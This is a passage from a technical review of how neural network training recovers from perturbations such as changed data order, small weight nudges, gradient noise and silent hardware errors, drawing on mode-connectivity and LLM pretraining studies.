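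Weights also keep moving after the outputs have largely settled. Kishino and colleagues followed Pythia models from step 120,000 to step 130,000. The squared distance from the starting weights grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, as in a random walk, while the KL divergence grew only with about the 0.2 power of the number of steps. Ten times as many steps meant about ten times the squared weight distance but only 1.6 times the KL divergence. A large weight distance between a perturbed run and its twin is therefore weak evidence that anything important has changed.

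### Comparison runs

These numbers are hard to interpret without repeated unperturbed runs, which show how much results ordinarily vary. Frankle and colleagues used three sets of starting weights and three data orders for each, for a total of nine combinations. Given the ordinary variation in ResNet-20's accuracy, a perturbed run that ends 0.1 percentage points lower shows no sign of lasting damage, while a drop of 2 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

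Such repeats are scarce for language models. The public Pythia collection includes them only for models with up to 410 million weights. Even an undisturbed run may not be a reliable baseline: Kishino and colleagues had to exclude two of the nine available 410-million-weight runs because their loss had spiked during training.

Isolating the effect of a perturbation requires keeping everything else the same. Kwok and colleagues gave the perturbed copy and its twin the same SGD noise and made the hardware's calculations reproducible. Without a perturbation, the two copies ended up identical, so any difference that appeared when one was perturbed came from the perturbation.

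Both copies also need the same amount of training. If the perturbed network gets extra steps to recover, the undisturbed one should get them too, or gains from longer training will look like recovery.

Another run with a different data order provides a baseline for judging how much the perturbed run differs from its twin. It should start from the same checkpoint as the perturbed run, because copies that separate later have less time to grow apart. Suppose a perturbed ResNet-20 matches its twin's accuracy but labels 9% of the test images differently. If a copy with a new data order also differs from the twin on 9%, the perturbation has changed the function as much as a reshuffle would, so the run has recovered in loss but not in function. If the perturbed run differs from its twin on only 0.5% of the images, it has almost recovered in function, and the barrier between those two networks will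 show whether it has also recovered in region.

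## Two runs from one checkpoint with different data order

Changing the data order is one of the mildest perturbations in ordinary training, because it leaves the weights, the images and the program alone. Anyone who repeats a run without fixing the random seed makes this change. The perturbation lasts for the whole run, since two copies of a network with different data orders get different mini-batches at every step. A bound on recovery time that requires the perturbations to stop therefore gives no guarantee here.

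### Instability analysis

Frankle and colleagues designed a test, instability analysis, to find out when the data order stops affecting the region where training ends:

1. Train a network for k steps and save a checkpoint.
2. Load the checkpoint twice and train both copies to the end, each with its own SGD noise.
3. Measure the barrier in error rate between the two finished networks.

The network at step k is "stable to SGD noise" if the barrier is below 2%. This threshold allows for ordinary variation and matches the rises in error that earlier researchers found along curved paths between solutions.

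Repeating the test for many values of k shows how the barrier changes as the copies share more of their training. Copies made after the last step are identical, so the barrier has to reach zero eventually, and the important result is how early it does.

Frankle and colleagues applied the test to five image classifiers. LeNet, a small network, classifies handwritten digits. ResNet-20 and the much larger VGG-16, which has 14.7 million weights, classify CIFAR-10 images. ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 classify photographs from ImageNet, a far harder dataset with 1,000 classes.

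Only LeNet was stable from the start, with error rising by less than one percentage point along the line between the two copies. For the other four networks, error along this line rose to the level of random guessing. ResNet-20 has an error rate of 8.3% after training, and random guessing has an error rate of 90%, so its barrier was about 82 percentage points.

All four became stable later in training. An epoch is one pass through the training images.

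| Network | Stable from | Share of training completed | Test error at that point | Final test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | the start | 0% | about 90% (untrained) | 1.7% |
| VGG-16 | step 1,000 | 1.5% | 20% | 6.3% |
| ResNet-20 | step 2,000 | 3% | 25% | 8.3% |
| Inception-v3 | epoch 28 | 16% | 33% | 22% |
| ResNet-50 | epoch 18 | 20% | 55% | 24% |

ResNet-20's region is therefore settled after only about five passes through the data. At that point the network still misclassifies a quarter of the test images, and its weights are closer to their random starting values than to their final ones. VGG-16's weights are also closer to their starting values when it becomes stable, but those of the two ImageNet networks are closer to their final values.

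These figures come from test images. On the training images, ResNet-50 became stable somewhat later, and Inception-v3 was not stable at any checkpoint examined. For the three smaller networks, training and test images gave nearly the same result.

Frankle and colleagues compared the copies at every epoch, not just at the end. ResNet-20 copies that separated at step 2,000 generally had no barrier between them at any later epoch. Copies that separated at the start quickly developed a barrier, which grew as the networks improved.

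### Whether shorter training explains the result

Copies made later also have fewer steps left to drift apart, which could by itself lower the barrier. To check this, the researchers trained every pair of copies for a full-length run after they separated and restarted the learning-rate schedule. The barriers for ResNet-20 and VGG-16 were indistinguishable from those measured without these changes.

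Shorter training was an unlikely explanation for the early onset in these two networks, because a ResNet-20 copy made at step 2,000 still trains for 61,000 of the 63,000 steps. The control would be more informative for ResNet-50, where copies that separate at epoch 18 train independently for only four-fifths of the full run, but Frankle and colleagues reported it only for the CIFAR-10 networks.

### Which kind of recovery this is

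ResNet-20 recovers its loss but not its region if the data order changes at the start of training, and recovers both if the order changes after step 2,000. If the target set is the original region, training therefore becomes an optimizing system with respect to data order after the first few epochs. This later tolerance is considerable, because the two copies each take tens of thousands of steps on differently composed mini-batches.

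The barrier between unpruned copies is unrelated to how many images they label differently, so recovery in function doesn't follow the same pattern. Sharing the first 2,000 steps put the copies in the same region but did not make their mistakes noticeably more alike. Disagreement declined only in two variants of ResNet-20, at the latest checkpoints.

A later experiment suggests that such a region also has some internal structure. Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, repeated the test with ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and the deeper ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100. The loss barrier again shrank quickly as the copies shared more epochs. But the curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move off the line, was higher between the copies than at either end. It remained higher even when the copies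 separated late enough for the loss barrier to be very small.

Higher curvature can keep a noisy process away even if the loss is flat. Imagine a canyon with a level floor and walls that close in towards the middle. Let y be the position along the floor, x the distance to the side, and g(y) the steepness of the walls, so that the loss is

L = ½ g(y) x²

Noise of strength T keeps pushing x away from zero, and the average value of x² settles at T/g(y). The walls push back, and where they narrow, part of that push points along the floor. This part is on average proportional to −T g′(y)/g(y), where g′(y) is the rate at which the walls steepen, so the state drifts towards the wider part of the canyon. Without noise, the push along the floor disappears. For SGD, T is roughly proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size.

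Di Carlo and colleagues tested this by placing networks partway along curved low-loss paths between independently trained solutions, then training them with SGD and returning them to the path every 15 steps. The networks drifted back to the nearer end, even where this meant a slightly higher loss. They drifted faster with smaller batches and higher learning rates, as the canyon model predicts. When they were not returned to the path, they moved off in other directions. The researchers did not run this test on the straight lines between copies with different data orders, so the only evidence for those copies is the bump in curvature. The effect is still a plausible reason why two copies in one region would stay apart instead of drifting together.

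### Learning rate, warm-up and batch size

LeNet's stability from the start shows that early sensitivity to data order isn't universal. In *Disentangling Linear Mode Connectivity*, Altıntaş, Bachmann and colleagues (2023) looked for the causes of this sensitivity. They started with a network that is stable from initialization, a handwritten-digit classifier with one hidden layer, and changed one thing at a time. All their copies separated at step 0, so the results show how large the barrier is after a split at initialization, but not how late the split must be for the barrier to disappear.

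With SGD at a learning rate of 0.1, the barrier on test images was 0.05 percentage points. With Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adjusts the step size separately for each weight, it was 2.86 points at a learning rate of 0.005 but only 0.06 at 0.001. Ten epochs of warm-up, during which the learning rate rises gradually at the start of training, reduced the 2.86 points to 0.23. Those epochs were only 5% of the run, which supports the view that early training determines the region.

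*The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) reports that varying the warm-up between 1 and 20 epochs made little difference to the barriers. This is compatible with the earlier result because all of those runs had some warm-up, while Altıntaş and colleagues compared ten epochs with none.

Altıntaş and colleagues concluded that batch size, momentum and weight decay (shrinking all the weights slightly at each step) made no significant difference. The batch size result is somewhat surprising, because smaller batches make the gradient noisier. Their figures show a partial exception in a two-layer network without relu or any similar function, trained with Adam at the higher learning rate. Cutting its batch size from 30,000 to 1,024 raised the barrier from 0.11 to 1.30 points, though both values are below the usual threshold.

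Adding layers also raised the barrier, as did training on harder image datasets, even after adjusting for their lower accuracy. Convolutional layers, which apply the same weights at every position in the image, gave a larger barrier than layers with the same local connections but separate weights for each position. These results fit the contrast between LeNet and the larger networks, which are deeper, convolutional and mostly trained on harder images.

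### Fine-tuned language models in separate regions

Data order can affect the region where fine-tuning ends, even though fine-tuning starts from a network that has already been trained extensively. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) found this in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* using BERT, a language model that researchers often fine-tune to classify text.

They examined 100 copies of BERT that another group had fine-tuned on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs where the task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second. For example, "The dog scared the cat" implies "The cat was scared by the dog", but not "The dog was scared by the cat". A model that only checks whether the same words appear in both sentences would wrongly accept the second pair.

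The researchers grouped the copies by the largest barrier on any stretch of the line between each pair. This measure detects a bump between two dips, which the ordinary barrier can miss if the bump is lower than the ends. The copies formed two clusters, with low barriers within each cluster and higher barriers between them.

| | Larger cluster (88 models) | Smaller cluster (12 models) |
|---|---|---|
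| Accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| Accuracy on pairs with the same words but no implication | 30.1% | 9.6% |

The second row comes from HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose such shortcuts. Chance accuracy is 50%, so both clusters did badly, but the smaller one accepted nearly every pair whose words matched. On ordinary pairs, the clusters' accuracy differed by only half a point, so that measure alone could easily miss the difference between them.

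Models in the smaller cluster tended to do better on a different part of HANS, where the shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any complete phrase inside it. The shortcut fails on "Unless the dog barked, the cat slept", which doesn't imply "The dog barked". Juneja and colleagues concluded that models in the smaller cluster make little use of grammatical structure and so don't use a shortcut that depends on it.

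Longer training did not generally bring the clusters together. In a second task, identifying duplicate questions, models near the boundary sometimes drifted towards the larger cluster, but those near the centre of either cluster moved further in. Here, unlike in ResNet-20, a change of region comes with a change in function.

Data order may not be the main cause. Each random seed also set the starting weights of the classifier head, a new final layer that turns BERT's output into an answer. When the researchers trained the head alone before fine-tuning the rest, the clear clusters disappeared. In a third task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, only the data order varied, and one of 48 models ended up apart from the others. That model did better than the others on sentences from unfamiliar sources.

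The pretrained model also matters. RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but longer pretraining, showed barriers of similar size without clear clusters. *Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models*, also from 2022, reports that copies of the language model T5 were always well connected after full fine-tuning on MNLI and on a sentiment task, even with different learning rates or batch sizes. The copies were sometimes poorly connected when training changed only adapters, which are small modules added to the network.

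Runs fine-tuned from a shared checkpoint often end up in the same linearly connected region, but this needs checking for each model and task. This matters for methods that average weights. *Task Vector Descent* (2026), for example, uses the results of Frankle and colleagues to motivate merging updates while a language model is fine-tuned on a sequence of texts. The argument depends on each update staying within such a region.

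### Repeated runs of language model pretraining

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. Repeating it is expensive, but *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added 45 new runs of the Pythia models to five existing ones, for a total of ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Each run takes 143,000 steps. A new seed usually changes the starting weights, the data order and the contents of the training sequences, because the program shuffles the documents before packing them into fixed-length sequences.

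Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was similar across seeds of the same size. The individual answers were not. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would happen by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement with the original run, measured by kappa, reached about 0.7 near step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. If chance agreement is 25%, as with evenly spread answers to four-option questions, a kappa of 0.5 means two models give the same answer about 63% of the time. The early peak probably reflects a wrong answer that all the models start with, not shared knowledge.

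These runs therefore mostly recover accuracy without recovering function. Similarly, simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activity extracted about the same amount of information about grammar and meaning from every seed, and this information emerged at similar points in training, but the models may still store or use it differently.

Changes in the models' outputs are consistent with this account. The early divergence between seeds that Fehlauer and colleagues measured occurs as models stop relying mainly on word frequency and begin to use context, which each seed at first does differently. In larger models, the seeds start to return slowly towards agreement when the models get better at using earlier text to predict later text. This is also near the end of the learning-rate warm-up, which the researchers acknowledged could distort the early phases.

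Two of the 50 runs, both of 410-million-weight models, failed to recover even in accuracy. Kishino and colleagues excluded them because of loss spikes, and their outputs were also much further from those of the other seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues saw unusual patterns in summary statistics of the two models' weights long before the models' test scores fell. Those patterns were of limited use as a warning, because final performance couldn't be predicted reliably until at least step 120,000 of 143,000. An unlucky seed can thus do lasting damage without a hardware or software fault, although the comparison doesn't show whether the starting weights or the data were responsible.

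The PolyPythias collection includes six runs at 160 million weights that separate those two causes. Three change only the data seed, and three change only the starting weights. Like the other runs in the collection, these differ from step 0, so they cannot be used to find when data order stops affecting which region a language model ends up in. Finding that point would require making several copies of a model partway through one pretraining run, finishing each with a different data order, and testing for a loss barrier between them.

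## A small nudge to the weights during training

A changed data order disturbs training at every step, so it can't show whether one brief perturbation is enough to change where a run ends. Kwok and colleagues tested this with an experiment they call spawn-and-perturb. As in Frankle and colleagues' instability analysis, they trained two copies of a checkpoint to the end and measured the barrier between them. This time both copies had identical SGD noise, and one started with a little noise added to its weights, so the experiment isolates the effect of that nudge. The experimenter can also choose the nudge's size, which is hard to do with SGD noise. If θ is the checkpoint's weights, the perturbed copy starts from

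θ′ = θ + σε

where ε is the noise, scaled to about the overall size of the network's starting weights, and σ sets the strength. With σ = 0.01, the nudge is about 1% of the initialization scale.

Kwok and colleagues used two kinds of noise. A batch perturbation is the gradient on a randomly chosen mini-batch, so it resembles one extra training step and points in a direction the weights are likely to move during training. A Gaussian perturbation is a separate random number for each weight, drawn from the same distribution as that layer's starting weights, so it has no preferred direction.

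### The first steps of training

The main experiments trained a version of ResNet-20 with about a million weights for 25,000 steps. The learning rate rose during the first 500 steps and then fell steadily.

At the start of training, a batch perturbation of 0.01% of the initialization scale produced a large barrier. The researchers then perturbed fewer and fewer weights, and changing a single weight by about 0.01% of its typical starting size was still enough. That change is smaller than the irregularities in ordinary hardware calculations, so repeating a run with the same random seed doesn't guarantee that training reaches the same region unless the calculations are exactly reproducible.

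The same nudges had much less effect when applied after 125 steps, or 0.5% of the run. The copies still had 99.5% of training ahead of them, including the steps with the highest learning rate, so a lack of time to drift apart can't explain the smaller effect. Halfway through the run, only nudges of about 10% of the initialization scale left any barrier.

The perturbed networks still reached about 89% accuracy on average, so their loss recovered even when they ended up in a different region. Because the loss has more than one solution, the timing of a nudge affects which one the network reaches as well as how long recovery takes.

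At the start of training, Gaussian and batch perturbations both caused high barriers, so direction mattered little. Later, the network tolerated Gaussian perturbations better than batch perturbations of the same size. A network's tolerance of random noise late in training therefore poorly predicts its tolerance of a nudge along the gradient.

Reordering the neurons did not lower the barriers. Kwok and colleagues thought it unlikely that the matching method had missed a better order, partly because the same method does lower barriers between networks with different starting weights. The copies' internal responses, compared using angular CKA, also differed more when the barrier was higher. Averaging the outputs of the original and perturbed ResNets gave higher accuracy when their internal responses were less alike, as one would expect if they made different mistakes.

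### How the copies separate

Chaotic systems are known for exponential growth of small differences, and a simple approximation predicts the same for gradient descent. If δ is the difference between the two copies' weights, then while δ is small, each step changes it to about

δ ← (I − ηH)δ

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves δ unchanged, η is the learning rate, and H describes the curvature of the loss, meaning how fast the slope changes in each direction. In a direction with curvature h, each step multiplies the difference by 1 − ηh. At the top of the hump in Flint's square-root function, h is −8, so a learning rate of 0.01 gives a factor of 1.08. If the curvature stayed the same, 100 steps would multiply the difference by about 2,200.

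Kwok and colleagues did not find exponential growth during training in either weight distance or the barrier. Nudges of different sizes also produced nearly the same growth curves, whereas the approximation predicts a distance proportional to the size of the nudge. A brief burst of fast growth that soon levels off could produce such curves, but the researchers did not identify the mechanism.

### An early turning point

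In *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025) independently found a similar change using nudges of size 10⁻⁷, roughly the relative precision of the 32-bit numbers that commonly store weights. They nudged VGG-16 and ResNet-20 at various steps, trained the copies with the same SGD noise, and compared them at later steps.

For VGG-16, a significant barrier appeared only if the nudge came at or before step 2,500 and the comparison came after it. The share of test images that the copies labelled differently followed a similar pattern. For ResNet-20, the turning point was between steps 100 and 500.

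VGG-16's turning point comes after step 1,000, by which Frankle and colleagues found the same architecture stable to a complete change of data order. This is odd, because one tiny nudge should disturb training less than reordering all the data. One experiment measured the barrier in loss and the other in error rate, so their thresholds may not be comparable.

Zhou and colleagues also tracked the empirical neural tangent kernel, a table of how a small training step on one image would change the network's output on another. The kernel changed rapidly before the turning point. Afterwards it kept changing, but its distance from any chosen reference point soon levelled off, which they describe as confinement to a narrow cone.

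A network can still have much to learn after it enters this cone, even though a tiny nudge no longer changes which region it ends up in. When the researchers replaced the network with a linear approximation partway through training, its final test accuracy was generally higher the later they made the switch.

### Training settings that change the sensitivity

Kwok and colleagues repeated their experiment with several changes to the training settings.

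| Change | Effect on stability |
|---|---|
| Warm-up for 20% of the run instead of 2% | more stable |
| 8 layers instead of 20, with wider layers | more stable |
| Adam instead of SGD | less stable |
| Batches of 512 images instead of 128 | reported as more stable in the main text, less stable in the appendix |
| Adding weight decay | reported as less stable in the main text, slightly more stable in the appendix |

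The wider, shallower network was the most stable of these. Adding the longer warm-up made it even more stable, but a nudge at initialization still produced a barrier. Reports conflict on the effects of batch size and weight decay.

### Nudges during language model pretraining

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on language models in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*. They trained a model with 77 million weights for 5,000 steps, nudged a copy of it at each of ten checkpoints, and trained the nudged and unnudged copies on the same later batches.

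The checkpoint at step 2,000 was the most sensitive. A nudge of 10⁻⁵ there changed 35.7% of the model's top next-token predictions within 200 steps. When the copies generated longer texts, only 0.8% were identical, because one different token changes the context for every later token. But the copies' average losses differed by at most 0.06.

Such a large change can leave the loss almost unaffected because many predictions are nearly tied. If a model gives one token a probability of 31% and another 30%, a tiny shift can reverse their order with almost no effect on the loss. On 200 questions about everyday physical situations, the nudge changed 28 answers, but accuracy stayed at 56%. From step 4,000, the same nudge changed none.

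In two more runs with different seeds, the most sensitive checkpoints were at steps 1,500 and 3,500, so the sensitive period was not confined to the start of training. Liu and colleagues did not measure loss barriers, so their copies may have computed different functions while staying in the same region of the loss landscape.

A falling learning rate may explain much of the later stability. Across the ten checkpoints, the learning rate correlated at 0.98 with how far apart the copies' updates were after 200 steps. But a falling learning rate can't explain the early stabilization of ResNet-20, which happened while the rate was still rising.

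These models were trained with AdamW, a form of Adam that keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares. Nudging either average separated the copies' updates about as much as nudging the weights did. The averages are part of the engine in Flint's terms, so damage to the engine had much the same effect as damage to the object. A checkpoint that contains only the weights is therefore not enough to continue an AdamW run exactly.

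Changing the batch order still had a larger effect than one nudge. At the sensitive checkpoint, the nudge made the copies' updates differ by 0.96 times the length of an update. Changing the batch order made them differ by about 1.43 times, close to the 1.41 expected for two unrelated updates of equal length.

Damping AdamW's updates at selected times also reduced the sensitivity. It cut the disagreement in top predictions from 35.7% to 0.83% but raised the validation loss by 0.11, so part of the stability came from the model learning less.

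OLMo-2 1B, an openly released model with 1.5 billion weights, was much less sensitive during continued pretraining. Nudges had changed 2.3% of its top predictions after 200 steps and the same share after 1,000, so by this measure the copies had neither drifted further apart nor come back together.

### Fine-tuning after short and long pretraining

In small image classifiers, pretraining greatly increases stability. Kwok and colleagues pretrained ResNet-50 on the 100-class image dataset CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. When fine-tuning started from a late pretraining checkpoint, nudges of up to 1% of the initialization scale left no measurable barrier, even when applied at the start of fine-tuning. The same network trained from random weights had large barriers.

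The fine-tuned copies returned to the same region but not to the same weights. The distance between them depended very little on the size of the nudge. They ended 39.4 apart with a nudge of 0.001% of the initialization scale, and 40.4 apart with one a thousand times larger.

Language models did not follow the same pattern. The researchers fine-tuned BERT models from the MultiBERT set, using checkpoints saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining. On two of the five tasks, the longest-pretrained version had the largest barriers, meaning that its final region was easier to change. On one of these tasks, deciding whether a sentence answers a question, that version also had the best accuracy after fine-tuning, at 91% compared with 84% for the shortest-pretrained one.

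OLMo-1B, an earlier model in the OLMo series, also had higher barriers after longer pretraining when the researchers fine-tuned it on school mathematics problems.

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found that longer pretraining can also harm performance after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B to follow instructions. The checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored about 2% lower on several standard tests than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, although it had been better before fine-tuning. An OLMo model with 7 billion weights showed no such decline when pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

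To look for the cause, Springer and colleagues trained small models on 4 to 128 billion tokens and added Gaussian noise to the finished weights. The same amount of noise did more damage the longer a model had trained. They did not train the models further after adding the noise, so the experiment measures the initial damage, not whether training can repair it. *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, also from 2025, reports a similar trend in Pythia models for noise proportional to each weight, but a less clear trend for noise of a fixed size.

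A simplified model shows how this could happen. Suppose a network multiplies two d-by-d tables of weights and learns the features of its task one at a time, strongest first. If feature n has strength s, learning it lowers the loss by s². It also gives the noise another way to affect the output. With noise of standard deviation γ on every weight, learning the feature changes the expected loss after the noise by

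2dγ²s − s² = (2dγ² − s)s

The feature helps only if its strength s is greater than 2dγ². With d = 100 and γ = 0.05, this threshold is 0.5. Learning a feature of strength 0.8 lowers the loss measured after the noise is added, but learning one of strength 0.2 raises it, even though both improve the undisturbed network.

Another possible explanation is the learning rate. According to Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, lowering it late in pretraining lets a model settle where the loss curves more sharply. Gradient descent with learning rate η can normally settle only where the curvature is below 2/η, so a lower learning rate raises the limit. Flint's function, for example, has a curvature of 16 at √2, which gives the threshold step size of 0.125. The same nudge increases the loss by more where the curvature is higher.

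Two larger models, SmolLM3-3B and Apertus 8B, fit this account. Their developers kept the learning rate constant for most of pretraining. Rofin and colleagues found that the models' sensitivity to noise stayed flat until the rate began to fall, then rose sharply. At the same point, SmolLM3 began to lose more of its general abilities during fine-tuning. The researchers acknowledged that this timing does not prove causation.

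Learning-rate decay is probably not the whole explanation. Springer and colleagues decayed the learning rate to zero in all their small models, and sensitivity still increased with the number of tokens. However, their longer runs also spent more steps at low learning rates, so the effects of token count and learning-rate decay are hard to separate.

### Noise at every step

Noise can also persist throughout a run, unlike a single nudge. In *Beyond Implicit Bias*, Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when such noise decreases. They trained GPT-2-small, a language model with 124 million weights, with a batch size of 64, then increased it to 512 after 60% of the run. Smaller batches make the gradient noisier.

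The loss dropped sharply, then followed almost the same curve as a run that had used large batches from the start, but with a delay. This delay was the only visible effect of the earlier noise on the later loss. When the researchers made the opposite change, the loss rose at once and then followed the curve of a noisy run.

After the noise decreased, the network gave slightly different probabilities to the possible answers than a low-noise network with the same loss did. The difference was about as large as that between two low-noise networks with different starting weights. The noise therefore added no detectable difference beyond ordinary variation between seeds, but recovery in function requires a much closer match.

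Vyas and colleagues proved that when the loss is a single bowl with constant curvature, the average of many noisy runs follows the noise-free path exactly. The slope is proportional to the distance from the bottom, so random errors that average to zero cancel out. If the loss has several low points, noise can send runs to different ones, and the argument no longer applies.

The language model saw each text only once. When the researchers trained networks with repeated passes over a smaller set of examples, the noisier runs eventually reached a lower test loss than the less noisy ones, so in that setting the noise affected the final result as well as the speed of training.

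Some developers train with differential privacy, which adds noise to the gradient to limit what a model can reveal about any one training example. This noise usually outweighs the noise from mini-batches and continues until the end of training. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (2025) therefore treats the ratio of noise to batch size as one of three quantities that predict the final loss, along with the size of the model and the number of steps. *VaultGemma* (2025) builds on this approach for a language model with a billion weights. Because training has no steps without added noise in which to recover, developers have to account for the noise when they choose the model size, batch size and length of the run.

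## Hardware errors during language model training

Hardware errors also cause unplanned perturbations in large training runs. Silent data corruption occurs when a chip returns a wrong number without signalling an error. The training program continues with the wrong number, so the error can spread through the rest of the calculation and change the weights.

Manufacturing defects, wear, heat and radiation can cause hardware errors. Error-correcting codes catch most accidental changes to numbers in memory, but the circuits that do the arithmetic have much less protection.

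### How often chips make silent errors

Google expected silent data corruption to affect the training of its largest Gemini model "every week or two", according to its technical report *Gemini* (2023). *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta attributed six interruptions in 54 days of training its 405-billion-weight Llama 3 model to such corruption, or about one every nine days.

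Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, looked for these errors in 35 million GPU-hours of training at ByteDance. (GPUs are the chips that most language models train on.) They confirmed 18 incidents, or one every eight days for a job on 10,000 GPUs. All came from defective GPUs that kept making errors, not from one-off events such as cosmic rays.

Testing GPUs before use does not prevent the problem. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 23 defective GPUs, also at ByteDance. Only a quarter of the faults showed up before the GPUs entered service, and 40% appeared after about a year of use. When the researchers replayed the calculations that had exposed the faults, some GPUs made an error every time and others about once in 100 million attempts.

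*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) lists 37 interruptions from "Numerics/Silent Data Corruption", 5.5% of the total, in a job on about 32,000 GPUs. The category also includes numerical failures with causes other than silent data corruption.

Counts of interruptions leave out errors that nobody noticed. Most of the incidents Lei and colleagues found had not triggered any of the training software's usual alarms, so training had continued with the wrong numbers.

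### Faulty and healthy machines side by side

Ma and colleagues obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests and paired each with a healthy one. Both machines in a pair ran the same training job, with software that fixed the order of every operation. This made healthy machines produce identical numbers, so any difference within a pair came from the faulty hardware.

The researchers first measured the errors from single training steps. After every step, they copied the healthy machine's weights to the faulty one so that errors would not build up. On the worst machine, the error in the gradient was at most 5.1% of the gradient's length. Some individual numbers in the calculation were wrong by more than a hundred times their correct size, but too few to change the whole gradient much.

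They then stopped copying the weights and trained a model with about 8 billion weights for 2,500 steps. The loss was almost identical on all the machines, but the weights on the faulty machines drifted steadily away from those on the healthy ones. One machine made no errors until step 450. Its weights matched those on the healthy machines exactly until then, and quickly diverged afterward.

The weights drifted about equally fast on most of the faulty machines, although some made errors millions of times more often than others. An error therefore seems mainly to start the drift. Once the weights differ at all, training itself drives them further apart, as it did after tiny perturbations in controlled experiments.

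Ma and colleagues concluded that the errors push models towards different minima. The drift alone doesn't establish this, because weights can move far apart within one low-loss region, and the researchers did not measure loss barriers. The runs also covered only 2.5% of a 100,000-step learning-rate schedule, so they were still far from their endpoints.

They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open language model with 7 billion weights, on six sets of multiple-choice questions, which gave them finished models to compare. For each set, they counted how many test answers from models trained on faulty machines differed from those of the model trained on a healthy machine. As a baseline, they trained another model on a healthy machine with the data in a different order.

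| Task | Answers changed by a new data order | Answers changed by faulty hardware |
|---|---|---|
| CosmosQA | 6.7% | 0–6.2% |
| MathQA | 56.8% | 0–42.2% |
| OpenbookQA | 18.7% | 0–17.4% |
| BoolQ | 5.3% | 0–4.1% |
| RACE | 10.0% | 0–7.0% |
| ScienceQA | 14.6% | 0–21.5% |

The last column leaves out two runs that failed completely. On five of the tasks, faulty hardware changed fewer answers than a new data order did. On ScienceQA, six of the 15 machines changed more answers than a new data order did, though some only slightly more. The paper's main text does not mention this exception. Accuracy was usually close to the healthy machine's, so most of these runs recovered in loss, but many did not recover in function.

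### Loss spikes and the time left to repair them

Both failed runs came from the same faulty machine and ended with zero accuracy, one on CosmosQA and one on RACE. Random guessing would have scored higher, so the models had presumably stopped giving valid answers.

On CosmosQA, the cause was a loss spike, a sudden jump in the training loss, near the end of fine-tuning. Other runs on the same task had spikes in the middle of fine-tuning, but further training brought their loss back down, and they finished with about 90% accuracy, about the same as on the healthy machine.

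The likely explanation is that the late spike left too few steps for recovery, as the bound on recovery time for simple models would predict. But there is only one clear case, and the late spike may instead have been more severe than the others.

Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, had more control over the errors because they injected them. They trained a model with 60 million weights for 1,000 steps and switched on a fault at step 500. The final loss was 4.30 both without a fault and with a one-step fault, and 4.35 with a nine-step fault. Longer faults caused a higher bump in the loss, and training took longer to recover from them.

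The frequency of faults mattered even more:

| Steps with a fault | Loss after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| None | 4.30 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.30 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.33 |
| 1 in 10 | 4.77 |
| Every step | 7.38 |

When faults are rare, training can repair the damage from one before the next occurs, but it cannot when a fault occurs at every step.

In a longer test of 10,000 steps, with a fault about every 100 steps, the final loss was 3.61, compared with 3.50 without faults. The fault-free run had reached 3.61 3,000 to 4,000 steps earlier, so each fault set training back by about 30 to 40 steps. These faults were far more frequent than in real training. Because they continued until the end, the test can't show whether the model would have caught up if they had stopped.

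In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) simulated permanent GPU defects in 7,664 training runs of two small GPT-2 models. Depending on the number format, 57 to 76% of the runs ended with a perplexity, a measure of prediction error calculated from the loss, within 1% of normal. The other runs either crashed or finished with a changed perplexity, in some cases without producing undefined values that would have signalled a problem.

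Some runs whose loss looked normal still scored lower on tests of word prediction and pronoun understanding. Their weights had also drifted from those of the fault-free run, but here the drift depended on the error rate. When errors occurred in 0.5% of steps or fewer, the weights stayed close to the fault-free ones, so the equal drift rates that Ma and colleagues saw may not hold for every kind of fault.

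Defects that began earlier did more harm in these simulations. This is consistent with late spikes being dangerous, because a permanent defect that begins earlier also acts for longer.

In *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics*, Pei, Lausen and Karypis (2025) trained language models on 12 faulty machines. At a moderate learning rate, the worst final loss was 0.17% above that of a healthy machine. At ten times that rate, training diverged on one machine, and they counted five machines as significantly worse.

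They then repeated the high-rate training from a checkpoint that a healthy machine had saved after warm-up. This time no machine ended significantly worse, which suggests that most of the harm had come during warm-up. But with different learning-rate and Adam settings, five machines that started after warm-up still ended significantly worse, even though the same stretch of training was smooth on healthy hardware. An early error can therefore do lasting harm if training is unstable, even with thousands of steps left.

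### Peak and final deviation

A large spike is easy to notice, but it may not be the error that does the most lasting damage. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, separated the two effects by comparing the loss of a faulty run with that of a clean run at every step:

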